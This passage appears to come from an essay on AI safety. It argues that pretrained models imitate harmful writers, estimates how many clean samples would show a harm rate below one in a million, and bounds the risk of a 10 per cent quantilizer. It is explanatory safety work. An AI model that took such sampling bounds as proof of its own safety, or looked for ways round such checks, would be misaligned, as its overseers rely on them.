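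None of these methods makes the base model safe. A pretrained model imitates a wide range of writers, including fraudsters, and its rate of harmful answers may be well above that of a careful employee. Developers can measure the rate by sampling, but they need a reliable way to recognise harm. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million answers with no harmful ones. If the rate is below one in a million, a 10 per cent quantilizer would give at most one harmful answer in 100,000 on prompts like those in the test.
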